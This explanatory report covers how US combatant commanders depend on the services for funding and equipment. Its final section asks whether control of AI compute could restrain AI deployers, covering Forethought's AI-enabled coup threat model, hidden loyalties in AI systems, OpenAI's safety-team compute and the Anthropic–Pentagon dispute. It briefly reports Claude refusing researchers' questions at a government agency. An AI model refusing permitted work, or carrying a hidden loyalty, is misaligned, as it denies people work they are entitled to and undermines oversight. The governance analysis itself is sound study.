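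For fiscal 2027, when the administration requested about $1.5 trillion for defence, several commands and two services reported no unfunded requirements. The Army, Navy and Air Force listed about $3 billion in total, all for construction, according to Breaking Defense. Paparo told a lawmaker, "I'm never satisfied with what we have," but said that his report showed no unfunded requirements, according to Breaking Defense's *FY27 budget request negates need for INDOPACOM spending wishlist* (2026).

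Two months later, in a separate report to Congress, Paparo asked for at least $122 billion, according to ThePrint's *US Pacific Command seeks $122 bn, warns of rising threat of war* (2026). The request included $67.4 billion for missiles, the largest item, and $18 billion to counter Chinese military control systems, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The two reports don't necessarily contradict each other. By law, the Indo-Pacific commander's yearly independent assessment covers everything the region requires, which can include items already in the budget. In the fiscal 2025 assessment, $15.4 billion of the $26.5 billion total was for programs the Pentagon had already approved. The June 2026 total may have a similar makeup. A commander may also find it awkward to tell Congress that the largest defence request in history left something out. The public figures don't show how much each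 explanation contributes.

### The Pacific and European initiatives

Congress has given Indo-Pacific Command more opportunities to argue for money than any other regional command. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021 created the Pacific Deterrence Initiative, which requires the Pentagon to show each year what it plans to spend on deterring China in the region. McGinn and colleagues compare the requests for the first three years with Congress's response. Figures for later requests come from GAO, the Department of Defense's *FY2026 Pacific Deterrence Initiative* and the Department of War's *FY2027 Pacific Deterrence Initiative*.

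| Fiscal year | Pentagon's request, $ billion | Congress, as counted by McGinn and colleagues, $ billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 4.68 | About 5 |
| 2023 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 2024 | 9 | 14.7 |
| 2025 | 9.9 | No comparable figure |
| 2026 | 10.0 | No comparable figure |
| 2027 | 11.7 | No comparable figure |

The first three rows probably overstate how far Congress exceeded the Pentagon's requests for the region. The 2024 figure is an authorisation, which permits spending but doesn't provide the money. GAO counts $29.5 billion in funding for the initiative's programs over the four years from 2022 to 2025, less than the $31.2 billion in the table for the first three. The Pentagon requested about $30 billion over those four years, so on GAO's count Congress provided roughly what it asked for. Congress may have counted programs under the initiative that the Pentagon had not.

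GAO's *Defense Budget* (2025), a report on the Pacific, describes the initiative as a label that the services and other Pentagon organisations attach to programs already in their own budgets, not a fund. Military officials told GAO that it works mainly as an accounting tool for reports to Congress. It gave Indo-Pacific Command no authority to buy equipment, and the command chooses only which of its own programs to include.

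The services apply the label differently. The Marine Corps included its main force on Okinawa, while the Navy left out its entire Pacific fleet of ships and submarines because it had been paying for them before the initiative existed. The Air Force included training ranges in Nevada and Alaska. The Army's headquarters was unsure which of its offices decided what to include. The initiative's total can therefore rise through new spending on the Pacific or through relabelling old spending.

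The commander's assessment for fiscal 2025 totaled more than two and a half times the initiative's $9.9 billion. The difference included $11 billion in needs that the Pentagon had not funded. The Pentagon's rules for the initiative also exclude munitions, which kept out $940 million for an anti-ship missile that the commander wanted and the services were already buying. GAO recommended clearer rules and a process for considering the commander's funded priorities, and the Pentagon agreed to both.

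Congress sometimes funds a commander's unfunded priorities directly. A 2024 supplemental act provided $542.4 million solely for Indo-Pacific Command's unfunded priorities, equal to about 15% of the command's list for that year. Officials then had to transfer the money to the accounts the Pentagon uses to buy and maintain equipment.

European Command had more influence over an earlier initiative because that one came with additional money. The Obama administration started what became the European Deterrence Initiative in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. From fiscal 2015 to 2021, Congress provided about $27 billion for it through appropriations for overseas operations, which were separate from the regular budget. The command's staff proposed projects in papers, and the Pentagon's Comptroller decided which to fund. The command could therefore ask for exercises, stored equipment and better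 airfields without competing against the services' other priorities.

The services still spent the money through their own accounts, so the commander chose what to request but did not buy it. Even so, GAO found that the initiative had brought more rotating forces and exercises to Europe. The commander's influence faded after the Pentagon moved the initiative into its regular budget in fiscal 2022. Pentagon organisations rarely added new programs, and requests fell to about $3.6 billion for 2024 and $2.9 billion for 2025. For 2026 the Pentagon published no separate budget for the initiative, saying it was following the new administration's priorities.

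### Whether commanders are involved enough

The commission that reviewed PPBE for Congress wanted to know whether commanders should have more control over money. McGinn and colleagues at George Mason University took up the question after interviewees in an earlier study complained about the existing arrangement. They reviewed laws, directives, budget documents and other commissions' reports, then interviewed current and former command staff, other government officials and people in industry.

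A March 2024 report concluded that the commands are "sufficiently integrated" into the process and that regional commanders should not get budgets for buying equipment. Special Operations Command already has such a budget, but it buys small quantities of specialised equipment, while a regional commander would need ships, aircraft and satellites. The report also argued that commanders with new purchasing authority would still face the existing delays. Approving a requirement usually took two and a half years, and a program office then waited more than two years between planning its spending and receiving the money.

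Two interviewees from industry disagreed. They thought the commands had too little part in the process and wanted Congress to fund them directly. An official in the Secretary's office who worked on urgent purchases complained instead that the services concentrated on their existing programs and did not make a priority of responding quickly to commanders' new needs. That problem could be addressed without direct funding, for example by having the Secretary's office press the services harder.

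The study has better evidence on what commanders are allowed to do than on what they get. According to the study, a commander's requests are likely to be funded if the commander makes them a clear priority and the Pentagon's senior political appointees support them. The second condition weakens this as a claim about commanders' influence, because a request that the Secretary supports would probably succeed under almost any system. The study doesn't count how many gaps on the priority lists the services later funded, which would be the most direct test.

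One of their arguments also seems weak. They reason that because Congress gave Indo-Pacific Command extra reports and hearings but no power to buy, such power must be unsuited to a regional command. Congress may have withheld it for other reasons, such as reluctance to upset the services or the companies and districts that depend on their programs.

A commander can give views at every stage and still be unable to change the result. In the drone example, the Army could legally leave the equipment out of its proposal unless the Secretary had directed the Army to include it. Title 10 requires the Army to meet the commands' requirements in general, but it doesn't specify which ones the Army must pay for first. A service therefore has more freedom over its budget proposal than over its existing forces, because it must send a battalion if the Secretary orders it to.

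The Army can delay a purchase even more easily, because moving it to the last year of a five-year plan requires no open refusal. The Deputy Secretary can reverse that choice in the program review, but the review covers hundreds of billions of dollars in a few months, and any choice that nobody has time to challenge stands. Congress can overrule both the Army and the Deputy Secretary, so a commander's direct access to Congress is more useful in a budget dispute than in a dispute about deployments. Even if Congress sides with the commander, the Army still gets the money, runs the contract and recruits the crews.

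The services therefore restrain commanders more through the budget than through deployments, but budget decisions take years to have an effect. Central Command could still fly from its unprotected airfields in 2027 despite the Army's decision, but doing so would be riskier around 2030. By then, the commander might be someone who neither requested the equipment nor knew about the request.

### What the commission recommended

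The commission's final report, issued in March 2024, recommended replacing PPBE with a new Defense Resourcing System that would tie budgets more closely to strategy, starting with stronger guidance from the Secretary. It also recommended letting the Pentagon move larger sums without prior approval, carry some operating money into the next year and start certain new programs under a temporary budget. These changes would help commanders mainly by letting a service respond faster once it had decided to help them.

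GAO notes that the commissioners urged the Pentagon to overcome the divide between the services' requirements and the commands', but they did not propose giving the commands new authority to budget or buy. They called one aspect of the Pacific Deterrence Initiative a good practice, but warned that staff had to sort programs by hand and judge for themselves what belonged in it.

The Pentagon published a plan for carrying out the reforms on 16 January 2025, four days before the change of administration. Its aims included linking strategy more closely to budgets and explaining priorities better to Congress. There is little public evidence of how much the Pentagon has finished since then. The replacement system was not yet in place in November 2025, when GAO still described the four phases of PPBE as the way the Pentagon decides what to request. The abolition of the joint requirements system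 in August 2025 affected the commanders more, because it gave the services greater authority over what to buy.

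## How military requirements are approved, and what happens when a service will not buy

Before a service buys a new weapon or vehicle, someone must approve a requirement, a formal statement of what the equipment must do. For 22 years, until the Secretary abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the largest requirements needed approval from the Joint Requirements Oversight Council. Commanders at war can request urgently needed equipment through a faster process, but they still depend on a service to buy it.

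### How the Council approved a requirement

The Council dates from 1986, and Congress wrote it into Title 10 a decade later. As worded while JCIDS was running, the U.S. Code's *Joint Requirements Oversight Council* directed it to identify, approve and rank gaps in joint capabilities, and to validate capabilities that a service or defence agency proposed. As with force requests, validation confirmed a need but did not supply anything to meet it.

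JCIDS, which the Joint Staff introduced in June 2003, set out how the Council did this work. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had complained the year before that the requirements system was broken. Each service had mostly defined its own needs, and the Pentagon often did not ask until late in development whether the services' equipment would work together. Under JCIDS, a proposal was supposed to start from what a joint force had to be able to do.

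If the Army had wanted a new system in 2015 to protect airfields from drones, it would have studied the gap in its defenses and written an Initial Capabilities Document, describing the problem and arguing that only new equipment would solve it. An officer in the Joint Staff's J-8 directorate, known as the gatekeeper, would have decided who needed to review the document. Specialists from the services, the commands and the Secretary's offices would have sent comments, and the Army would have answered them. The largest proposals went on to a board under the J-8 director and then to the Council, which recorded its decision in a memorandum.

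The Army would next have compared possible designs and returned with a Capability Development Document, which listed the few key performance parameters that the system had to meet. One might have required the radar to detect a small drone at five kilometres, and preferably at ten. If the radar reached only four in tests, the Army would have had to go back and ask for a lower minimum.

Commanders rarely wrote these documents, but they could comment on them, and the law required the Council to seek their views. GAO reported in 2008 that the services had sponsored 67% of the initial proposals since 2003, and that the Council had validated virtually all the proposals that completed the process.

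Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Breaking Defense that the Council's members "never met a military service requirement they didn't like". Mark Gunzinger, a retired Air Force colonel and former Pentagon official, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the vice chiefs supported each other's requirements in return for support for their own. A high approval rate could also mean that sponsors fixed or dropped weak proposals before the Council saw them, but a body that almost never rejected a proposal seems unlikely to have kept the services to the commanders' priorities.

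### Why approval did not bring money

Critics complained most about the gap between approving a need and paying for it. In the opinion article *JCIDS is dead. Thank God. Here's what comes next*, former Pentagon official Greenwalt (2025) says that services wrote documents, the Council approved them a couple of years later, and then nothing happened. The Council could validate the Army's drone defences, but the Army still decided in its own budget proposal whether to fund them.

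Greenwalt and his co-author Dan Patt estimated that a document could spend 800 days or more in the process. If the Army had submitted one on 1 January 2024, approval after 800 days would have come on 11 March 2026. The Army would then have been starting its fiscal 2028 proposal, so the first money could have arrived in October 2027, three years and nine months after the submission. Drones would have changed a lot by then, and the Army could still have chosen to fund something else.

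Eric Felt, a former Air Force space official, told Breaking Defense that the most successful recent programs had all been exempt from JCIDS for one reason or another (*Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform*). This suggests JCIDS may hold programs back, but the Pentagon tends to exempt programs that already have urgent needs and strong support from senior officials, and those would probably have done well anyway.

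A senior service official, speaking anonymously to Breaking Defense, defended the Council's review as an important check for rigour because it let the joint force see what each service was building. The official gave the example of the Army buying small drones for the Pacific, where commanders need aircraft that can cross very long distances.

### What replaced the system

Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, kept joint approval only where the law requires it. According to the Office of the Secretary of War's copy of their memorandum, a document now counts as a joint requirement only if the Vice Chairman signs a memorandum that justifies the need and cites the law that makes the requirement joint. The Joint Staff then has 15 days and one round of comments to settle the requirement. The Joint Staff returns any other document to the service, which makes its own decision.

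The Council draws its yearly list of Key Operational Problems from the National Defense Strategy and the joint plans for fighting a war. One problem might be defending overseas airfields against large numbers of cheap drones. This describes what a force has to achieve, and the solution could be a radar, a jammer or a different way of parking aircraft.

Two new bodies work on the ranked problems. The Mission Engineering and Integration Activity, under the Pentagon's research and acquisition chiefs, analyses each problem, describes it to companies and runs experiments with equipment that companies and the services offer. The Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board, which the Vice Chairman and the Deputy Secretary co-chair, picks some of the top problems each year and recommends where to put money. It can also recommend starting or ending programs and, in exceptional cases, single out one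 service's requirement for change or termination.

The money comes from the Joint Acceleration Reserve. When the Pentagon sets spending limits for the services' budget proposals, CAPE proposes a share of the total to hold back. If the Pentagon planned to spend $1 trillion and held back 1%, the reserve would be $10 billion. The alignment board could then recommend spending $360 million of it on Central Command's last three sets of airfield defences. The Army would still buy and operate the equipment, but the Deputy Secretary would not have to take $360 million out of the Army's finished plan, because the money would have been set aside before the services planned their budgets.

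Under the memorandum, the Pentagon allocates the reserve during the yearly program review and includes it in the budget request. A problem chosen for funding in the autumn 2026 review would get money in October 2027 at the earliest, and only if Congress agreed. That is much faster than 800 days of review followed by a budget cycle. Greenwalt instead describes the reserve as money that the Pentagon allocates in the year it spends it, which would be faster still.

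The detailed rules followed in January 2026. *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* (Bertuca, 2026) reported on 30 January that the Pentagon had formally put the replacement in place, which gives the Council a new role and the services more authority, and links requirements more closely to funding. The rules also renamed the ranked problems Joint Operational Problems.

Lawmakers had proposed similar changes. In the summer of 2025, the House Armed Services Committee proposed that the Council stop validating detailed documents, and hoped to cut the process from 800 days to about five months. The Senate committee wanted to end the Council's validating powers and let service officials manage requirements for groups of similar technologies.

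### What a commander can submit now

A commander can still send the Joint Staff an integrated priority list, because the memorandum requires the Joint Staff to keep receiving and ranking the commands' needs. The commander can use the list to argue that a gap belongs among the ranked problems. If the gap is added, the command can help describe the problem and take part in experiments on it. Commanders can also submit urgent needs through a separate procedure.

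The alignment board takes its topics from the top of the Council's list or from its two chairs, the Vice Chairman and the Deputy Secretary. A commander cannot submit a topic directly, so one whose problem ranks low has to persuade a chair to nominate it. Hegseth and Feinberg left the rest of the board's membership to be set by a charter. If a need requires a service's own equipment program, the commander has to persuade that service.

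Commanders arguably gained from the change. The new system begins with a problem that commanders face, while the old one mostly began with a service's document. A high-ranked problem can now bring money, and the Deputy Secretary, who outranks every service chief, helps decide where it goes. Commanders probably lost little when they lost the Council's review, since the Council approved almost everything.

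One argument that the combatant commands lost out is that the alignment board will handle a few problems a year, while the services set thousands of requirements with less joint scrutiny than before. Nobody outside the Army now has a routine chance to stop it from buying a drone with too little range for the Pacific. The alignment board can step in, but only if someone notices the problem and raises it. The service vice chiefs also still sit on the Council that ranks the problems, so they could continue to trade support as Gunzinger described.

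Supporters of the reform have doubts about who will speak for the commanders. Greenwalt wants the commands to have a stronger, more explicit role in the experiments, because he sees a risk of excess bureaucracy under the acquisition officials. Gunzinger objects that the Secretary's policy office, which writes the National Defense Strategy, has no part in the alignment board. The directors of CAPE and J-8 serve as the board's two secretaries. Greenwalt also writes that the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 moved power to the combatant commanders, while the memorandum moves it to the place where strategy meets the budget. On that reading, the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman gain the most.

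Commanders whose problems rank near the top of the list are probably better off, especially if no service wanted to pay for the solution. Those with smaller or more local problems have little to gain from the reserve and a little less protection against a service that buys the wrong thing. Outsiders will find it hard to count the commanders in each group, because the reserve's money ends up in the services' ordinary budget lines.

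### Urgent needs in a war

Even a successful request to the alignment board takes at least a year to result in funding. For needs that cannot wait, a combatant commander can submit a **joint urgent operational need**. It applies to an operation already under way, where the lack of a capability could cost lives or cause a critical mission to fail. A **joint emergent operational need** covers the same risks in an operation the commander expects soon.

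A unit or headquarters in the field usually starts the request, and the combatant commander must endorse it. Under the JCIDS procedures, a J-8 official validated urgent needs, normally within 15 days. Emergent needs went to the Vice Chairman, who chose a board to validate them, normally within 31 days. The Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, an office under the Pentagon's acquisition chief, then found a service or agency to provide a solution. The Pentagon aimed to have the equipment in use within two years.

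Hegseth and Feinberg kept both kinds of request when they abolished the rest of JCIDS, but told the Joint Staff to simplify them. They also told the acquisition chief's office to give urgent needs more support, and let it recommend new authority or funding for them.

The service that takes on an urgent need usually has to fund it, within the limits on moving money between programs. The Secretary has special authority to waive some purchasing rules and use other available funds, up to a yearly limit. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress also appropriated extra money, and a Pentagon organisation set up to defeat roadside bombs paid for many of the devices used against them.

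Approval can therefore come long before the equipment. If Central Command submitted its need for five sets of drone defences as urgent, J-8 might approve it within two weeks. The Army would then have to find $600 million midway through the fiscal year, when it had already promised most of its money to other programs. If the Army doubted the need, it could take months to find the money.

The system for urgent needs was also hard to follow. GAO reported in 2011 that at least 31 Pentagon organisations helped handle them, and that the department had spent or set aside about $77 billion for urgent needs over six fiscal years. With so many offices involved, a request could easily wait in one while another assumed that someone was dealing with it.

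### Mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq

By 2004, roadside bombs were killing and wounding large numbers of Americans in Iraq, many of them in Humvees. The Humvee is light and has a flat underside, so a blast beneath it goes straight up into the cabin. Since the 1970s, armies in southern Africa had used trucks with V-shaped hulls, which push the blast outward. American bomb disposal teams had a few such vehicles, which the Pentagon calls mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles, or MRAPs.

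In February 2005, Marines in western Iraq sent an urgent request for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs) to the Marine Corps' own development command in Virginia, not to the Joint Staff. The Marine Corps bought Humvees with more armour instead. In December 2008 the Pentagon's Inspector General reported that officials at the command had not planned how to meet the request, sought money for it or presented it to the Marine Corps' requirements council.

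Commanders in Iraq tried again through the joint process in 2006, requesting 185 vehicles in May and 1,000 in July. The Joint Staff approved both requests, and the Pentagon sought bids in November. By the end of the year the approved total had risen to about 4,000, but very few were being built. The main manufacturer was a small company that had never built vehicles in such numbers.

Robert Gates, who became Secretary in December 2006, recalls in his memoir *Duty* learning from a USA Today report in April 2007 that no Marines had died in more than 300 bomb attacks on the vehicles in Anbar province. On 2 May, he made the vehicles the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. He set up a task force that reported to him and gave the program first access to scarce materials such as armour steel. Congress paid with extra wartime money, so the services did not have to give up their own programs. Factories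 that had built fewer than 100 vehicles a month early in the year were building more than 1,000 a month by December.

Gates puts the final purchase at about 27,000 vehicles and nearly $40 billion. More than 26 months passed between the Marines' first request and his decision. Contracts and factories would have taken some of that time anyway, but the Marine Corps spent most of the first 15 months on a different solution.

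The Marine Corps had plausible reasons for not buying mine-resistant vehicles. Armoured Humvees were already in production, and waiting for a better vehicle would have left Marines in worse vehicles in the meantime. Mine-resistant vehicles weighed from about seven tons to more than 20. They could be too wide for narrow streets and too heavy for bridges, and they rolled over more easily. A fleet of them would slow down a force that expects to arrive by ship and move quickly. Many officials also expected the war to shrink before new vehicles could arrive in large numbers. The Army and the Marine Corps were planning a new light vehicle, and feared that buying the heavy trucks would use up the money for it.

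Later events supported some of these concerns. In November 2007 the Marine Corps cut its order from 3,700 vehicles to 2,300, because attacks in Anbar had fallen and the vehicles could not follow Marines off the roads. The first models also did badly on Afghanistan's tracks, so in June 2009 the Pentagon ordered a lighter version, which began arriving there that October. In a 2012 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued that the heavy vehicles had saved no more lives than medium armoured ones that cost about a third as much. The Pentagon disputed this and credited the vehicles with saving thousands of lives.

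The Marine Corps might therefore have been right to prefer something cheaper, but its failure to answer the Marines in Anbar is much harder to defend. If it had refused and given reasons, the refusal would have gone up to the Joint Staff or the Secretary, who could have compared the armoured Humvee with the alternative in 2005.

### Surveillance drones for Iraq and Afghanistan

Gates had a similar dispute with the Air Force, which already owned the equipment that commanders wanted. Its Predator and Reaper drones could watch a road or a house for many hours and send video to troops nearby. The Air Force measured their supply in orbits. An orbit keeps one drone over an area around the clock and takes about four aircraft, because the others are flying to or from the area or under repair.

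Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted many more orbits than the Air Force was flying. In a speech to its officers at Maxwell Air Force Base on 21 April 2008, Gates said that getting more surveillance to the wars had been "like pulling teeth". He had just set up another task force, reporting to him, to find equipment and people the services could send within months. One solution was to put cameras and other sensors on small propeller aircraft already sold to civilians. The first reached Iraq in June 2009.

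In early June 2008 Gates forced out the Air Force's secretary, Michael Wynne, and its chief of staff, General Michael Moseley. The reason he gave was the service's poor control of nuclear weapons and parts, though disagreements over drones and fighter purchases had already strained relations.

In April 2009, Gates announced that the Pentagon would pay for 50 drone orbits by fiscal 2011 from its regular budget. He described this as 62% more than the current level and 127% more than a year or so earlier, which implies about 31 orbits in spring 2009 and 22 in early 2008. Moving the money from wartime supplements to the regular budget let the Air Force plan for crews and repairs, and meant it would have to propose a cut openly if it later wanted fewer drones.

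The Air Force did not think it had been slow. It had roughly doubled its orbits since early 2007 and was ahead of its own plan. It required a trained pilot to lead each drone crew, and had to take those pilots from other aircraft. At its planning figure of ten crews per orbit, going from 24 orbits to 50 would take 260 more crews. The instructors who could train them were flying missions over Iraq. Some leaders also worried about a war against an enemy with modern air defences, which could easily shoot down a slow drone, and wanted to spend the money on F-22 fighters.

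Part of the crew shortage came from the Air Force's own rule about who could fly drones, since the Army let enlisted soldiers fly its drones. The Air Force began training officers who were not pilots to operate drones soon after the dispute became public. But the shortage was real. GAO reported in 2014 that the service had been short of drone crews for years, and in 2015 the Air Force cut its orbits from 65 to 60 to relieve them. Gates got the drones into the air faster, but this was still straining crews four years after he left office.

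In both cases the delay ended when the Secretary set up a small group that reported directly to him and found money outside the services' normal plans. He could do this for only a few programs at a time. Gates has written that the Pentagon, in its ordinary routines, treated the wars as a distraction from preparing for future ones. A commander whose problem did not reach the Secretary had to rely on those routines.

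### Two commands with their own budgets

Congress decided that two commands should not have to depend on the services for their most specialised equipment. After the failed Iran rescue, the services rebuilt their special operations forces slowly, and the Air Force repeatedly put off buying the aircraft that carry them at night and at low level. In November 1986 Congress ordered the creation of Special Operations Command and gave special operations a separate budget category, Major Force Program 11. The command now writes its own budget proposal, while the services still pay its people and provide standard items such as rifles and trucks. Cyber Command also long depended on the services, which trained and equipped its teams to different standards. Congress first gave it a small purchasing authority, then, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022, control over planning and budgeting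 for its cyber forces, starting with fiscal 2024.

### What a slow supplier restrains

The slow delivery of mine-resistant vehicles did not change US aims in Iraq. In January 2007, when there were still only hundreds of the vehicles in the country, President George W. Bush ordered five more brigades there. The brigades went in armoured Humvees and other vehicles. Commanders adapted by changing routes, avoiding some roads and sending engineers ahead to look for bombs, but the troops bore most of the added danger.

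The shortage of drones mainly limited how much commanders could do. A raid on a bomb-making network might need days of continuous video first, so a commander with 20 drone orbits and 30 places worth watching had to delay some raids. The war's purpose did not depend on any one raid, but a campaign with fewer raids could take longer or fail.

When a service is slow to supply a capability that has no substitute, a commander may be unable to achieve an aim. A commander who cannot get missile defences for a port might have to advise the Secretary against using the port. But the commander can only advise, and civilian leaders may go ahead anyway. President Jimmy Carter approved the Iran hostage rescue although no one had built a force for it, and eight servicemen died when it failed.

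Neither service meant to stop the war by withholding equipment. The Marine Corps had thousands of people fighting in Anbar when its officials let the request for vehicles lapse, and the Air Force was flying over Iraq every day. The services disagreed with commanders about equipment and about how much to save for later wars. Slow purchasing was a poor way for anyone in either service to act on doubts about the war, because the service's own people were the first to suffer.

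## Whether control of AI compute could restrain those who deploy AI

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence depend on separating supply from use, as the US military does. Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. Deployment means putting a trained model to work, for instance in a public chatbot or a military planning system. If one organisation holds the compute or the model and another directs its use, the holder might restrain the user by limiting or cutting off the supply.

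A developer trains an AI model, a host runs it on its own machines, and a user gives it tasks. One company may do two or all three of these jobs.

### Compute as a point of control

Regulators are interested in compute because it is physical. An inspector can find a large data centre, and a government can stop a shipment of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that policy proposals treat compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, unlike training data or a model's abilities. But the paper also finds that these proposals assume technical controls without showing that they work.

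Egan and Heim proposed early on that the US government require cloud companies to check who rents compute for advanced AI, much as banks check customers to prevent money laundering. Later researchers proposed four jobs for the companies: securing the machines, keeping records, verifying what customers tell them and enforcing rules. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews this work, suggests that these duties could in principle also apply to inference, the running of a finished model.

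*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for a "pause button". Manufacturers would build limits into chips, such as a cap on how much calculation they can do or a licence they need to run. A global registry would track chips from the factory to the buyer. These measures mainly target training, which uses a great deal of compute in one project.

Deployment is harder to police because the compute is spread over many customers and tasks. Since closed models run in the cloud, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies report any unauthorised customer whose inference passes a threshold set above the compute used to train the model. If training took 10²⁶ calculations and a long answer takes 10¹⁵, a customer would have to request 100 billion long answers to match the training run. The rule would catch someone running a vast automated workforce,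 but it would miss someone who needed only one good plan for an attack.

Hosts could monitor what customers do as well as how much compute they use. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers automated checks on selected customers and alarms for unusual patterns, such as a long search for software weaknesses. It questions whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal and commercially viable, and whether misuse would stand out from ordinary heavy use.

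*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that chips able to inspect their own calculations would contain a government-mandated security weakness, and at worst would let the government watch all AI computing done on them. Users can also avoid cloud companies entirely, because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, and anyone with enough chips can then run a copy. For this reason, *Beyond Training* considers control through cloud companies necessary but insufficient.

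In most of these schemes the host enforces rules for a government. That might restrain a company or a criminal, but it would restrain the government only if the host could also refuse the government's orders. Whom the host restrains therefore depends on who instructs it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a provider able to enforce a state's export controls could, under different governance, monitor a shared pool of compute on behalf of its users.

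### Preventing a coup

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and other workers, which spreads power through a society. They argue that AI surpassing human experts could let a government replace those people with systems loyal to one leader. They stress that this would take AI far more capable than the systems of 2025.

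Among other remedies, they propose that contracts between AI companies and governments give each side significant bargaining power, including a veto over particularly dangerous projects or deployments. Inside a company, more people would have to approve projects that use a lot of compute, and no small group would have much more compute than everyone else. The company would also tell trusted outsiders who was using its AI, for what, and with how much compute.

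They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but say that no one can unilaterally remove certain others, including "technically enforced terms of service".

They also recommend that armed forces buy AI from several independent providers, so that one company could not subvert every system with a hidden loyalty. This weakens each supplier's veto, because a government with several suppliers can drop one that refuses on ethical grounds instead of negotiating with it. The veto would survive if all the suppliers insisted on the same limit, or if a law imposed it on them.

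### OpenAI's promise to its safety team

In July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team was to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups (Goldman, 2024).

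Six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reassessed the team's budget every quarter. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. In April 2026 Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by the New Yorker, put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. Much of this comes from unnamed people, but the accounts agree that the share was small.

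One of Fortune's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. If the compute in question was 100 units a year, 20% in each of four years would give the team 80 units, while 5% a year would give it 20. OpenAI could also reach 20 by providing one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. The team lasted about ten months, so if the promise meant 20 units over four years, OpenAI could have given it 1% and not yet broken the promise.

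The case is good evidence that control of compute can restrain people who need it, but the restraint worked against safety. OpenAI's leaders controlled the chips and decided what to deploy, while the researchers meant to make the AI safer had to ask for a share. The researchers were like the commander waiting for the Army to fund drone defences. But the commander can appeal to the Secretary, while the researchers' requests went to the same leaders who turned them down.

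In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks after the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Fortune reported. The Associated Press reported another pause in September. Both times OpenAI was halting its own work, and the reports attribute the pauses to the company as a whole, not to a particular person or team. A pause would be evidence of restraint by a supplier only if a separate group that controlled the chips had ordered it over the objections of those who wanted to continue.

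### Anthropic's terms of use

The fullest test of whether a supplier can restrict a military user is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used special versions called Claude Gov, whose terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines would kill without human control. The Pentagon's security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while those limits were in place.

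The limits on how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's model existed only in the contract. Anthropic supplied a finished model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, and could not then see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. It could not update the model the way a software company updates a program, because the Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new version, which then replaces the old one completely. Anthropic could decline to supply the next version, but it had no technical way to stop the Pentagon from using the current one for surveillance.

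In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

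On 24 February 2026 the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic as either dangerous to national security or essential to it.

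Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. He gave the Pentagon up to six months to switch. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him a new draft and wrote that they were "very close here".

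### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued over each designation. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for the company on one of them, finding that the government had retaliated against it for its public criticism. The law behind that designation, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. By the time of the ruling, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could reach into a model already in use.

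On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That act covers manipulation by "any person". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. It also found that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, not its public statements, had prompted the order.

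The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, which makes its ruling weaker evidence that Claude was in fact unreliable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's suggestion that a possible operation would break its terms. The California record makes both look less serious. It describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Amodei also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

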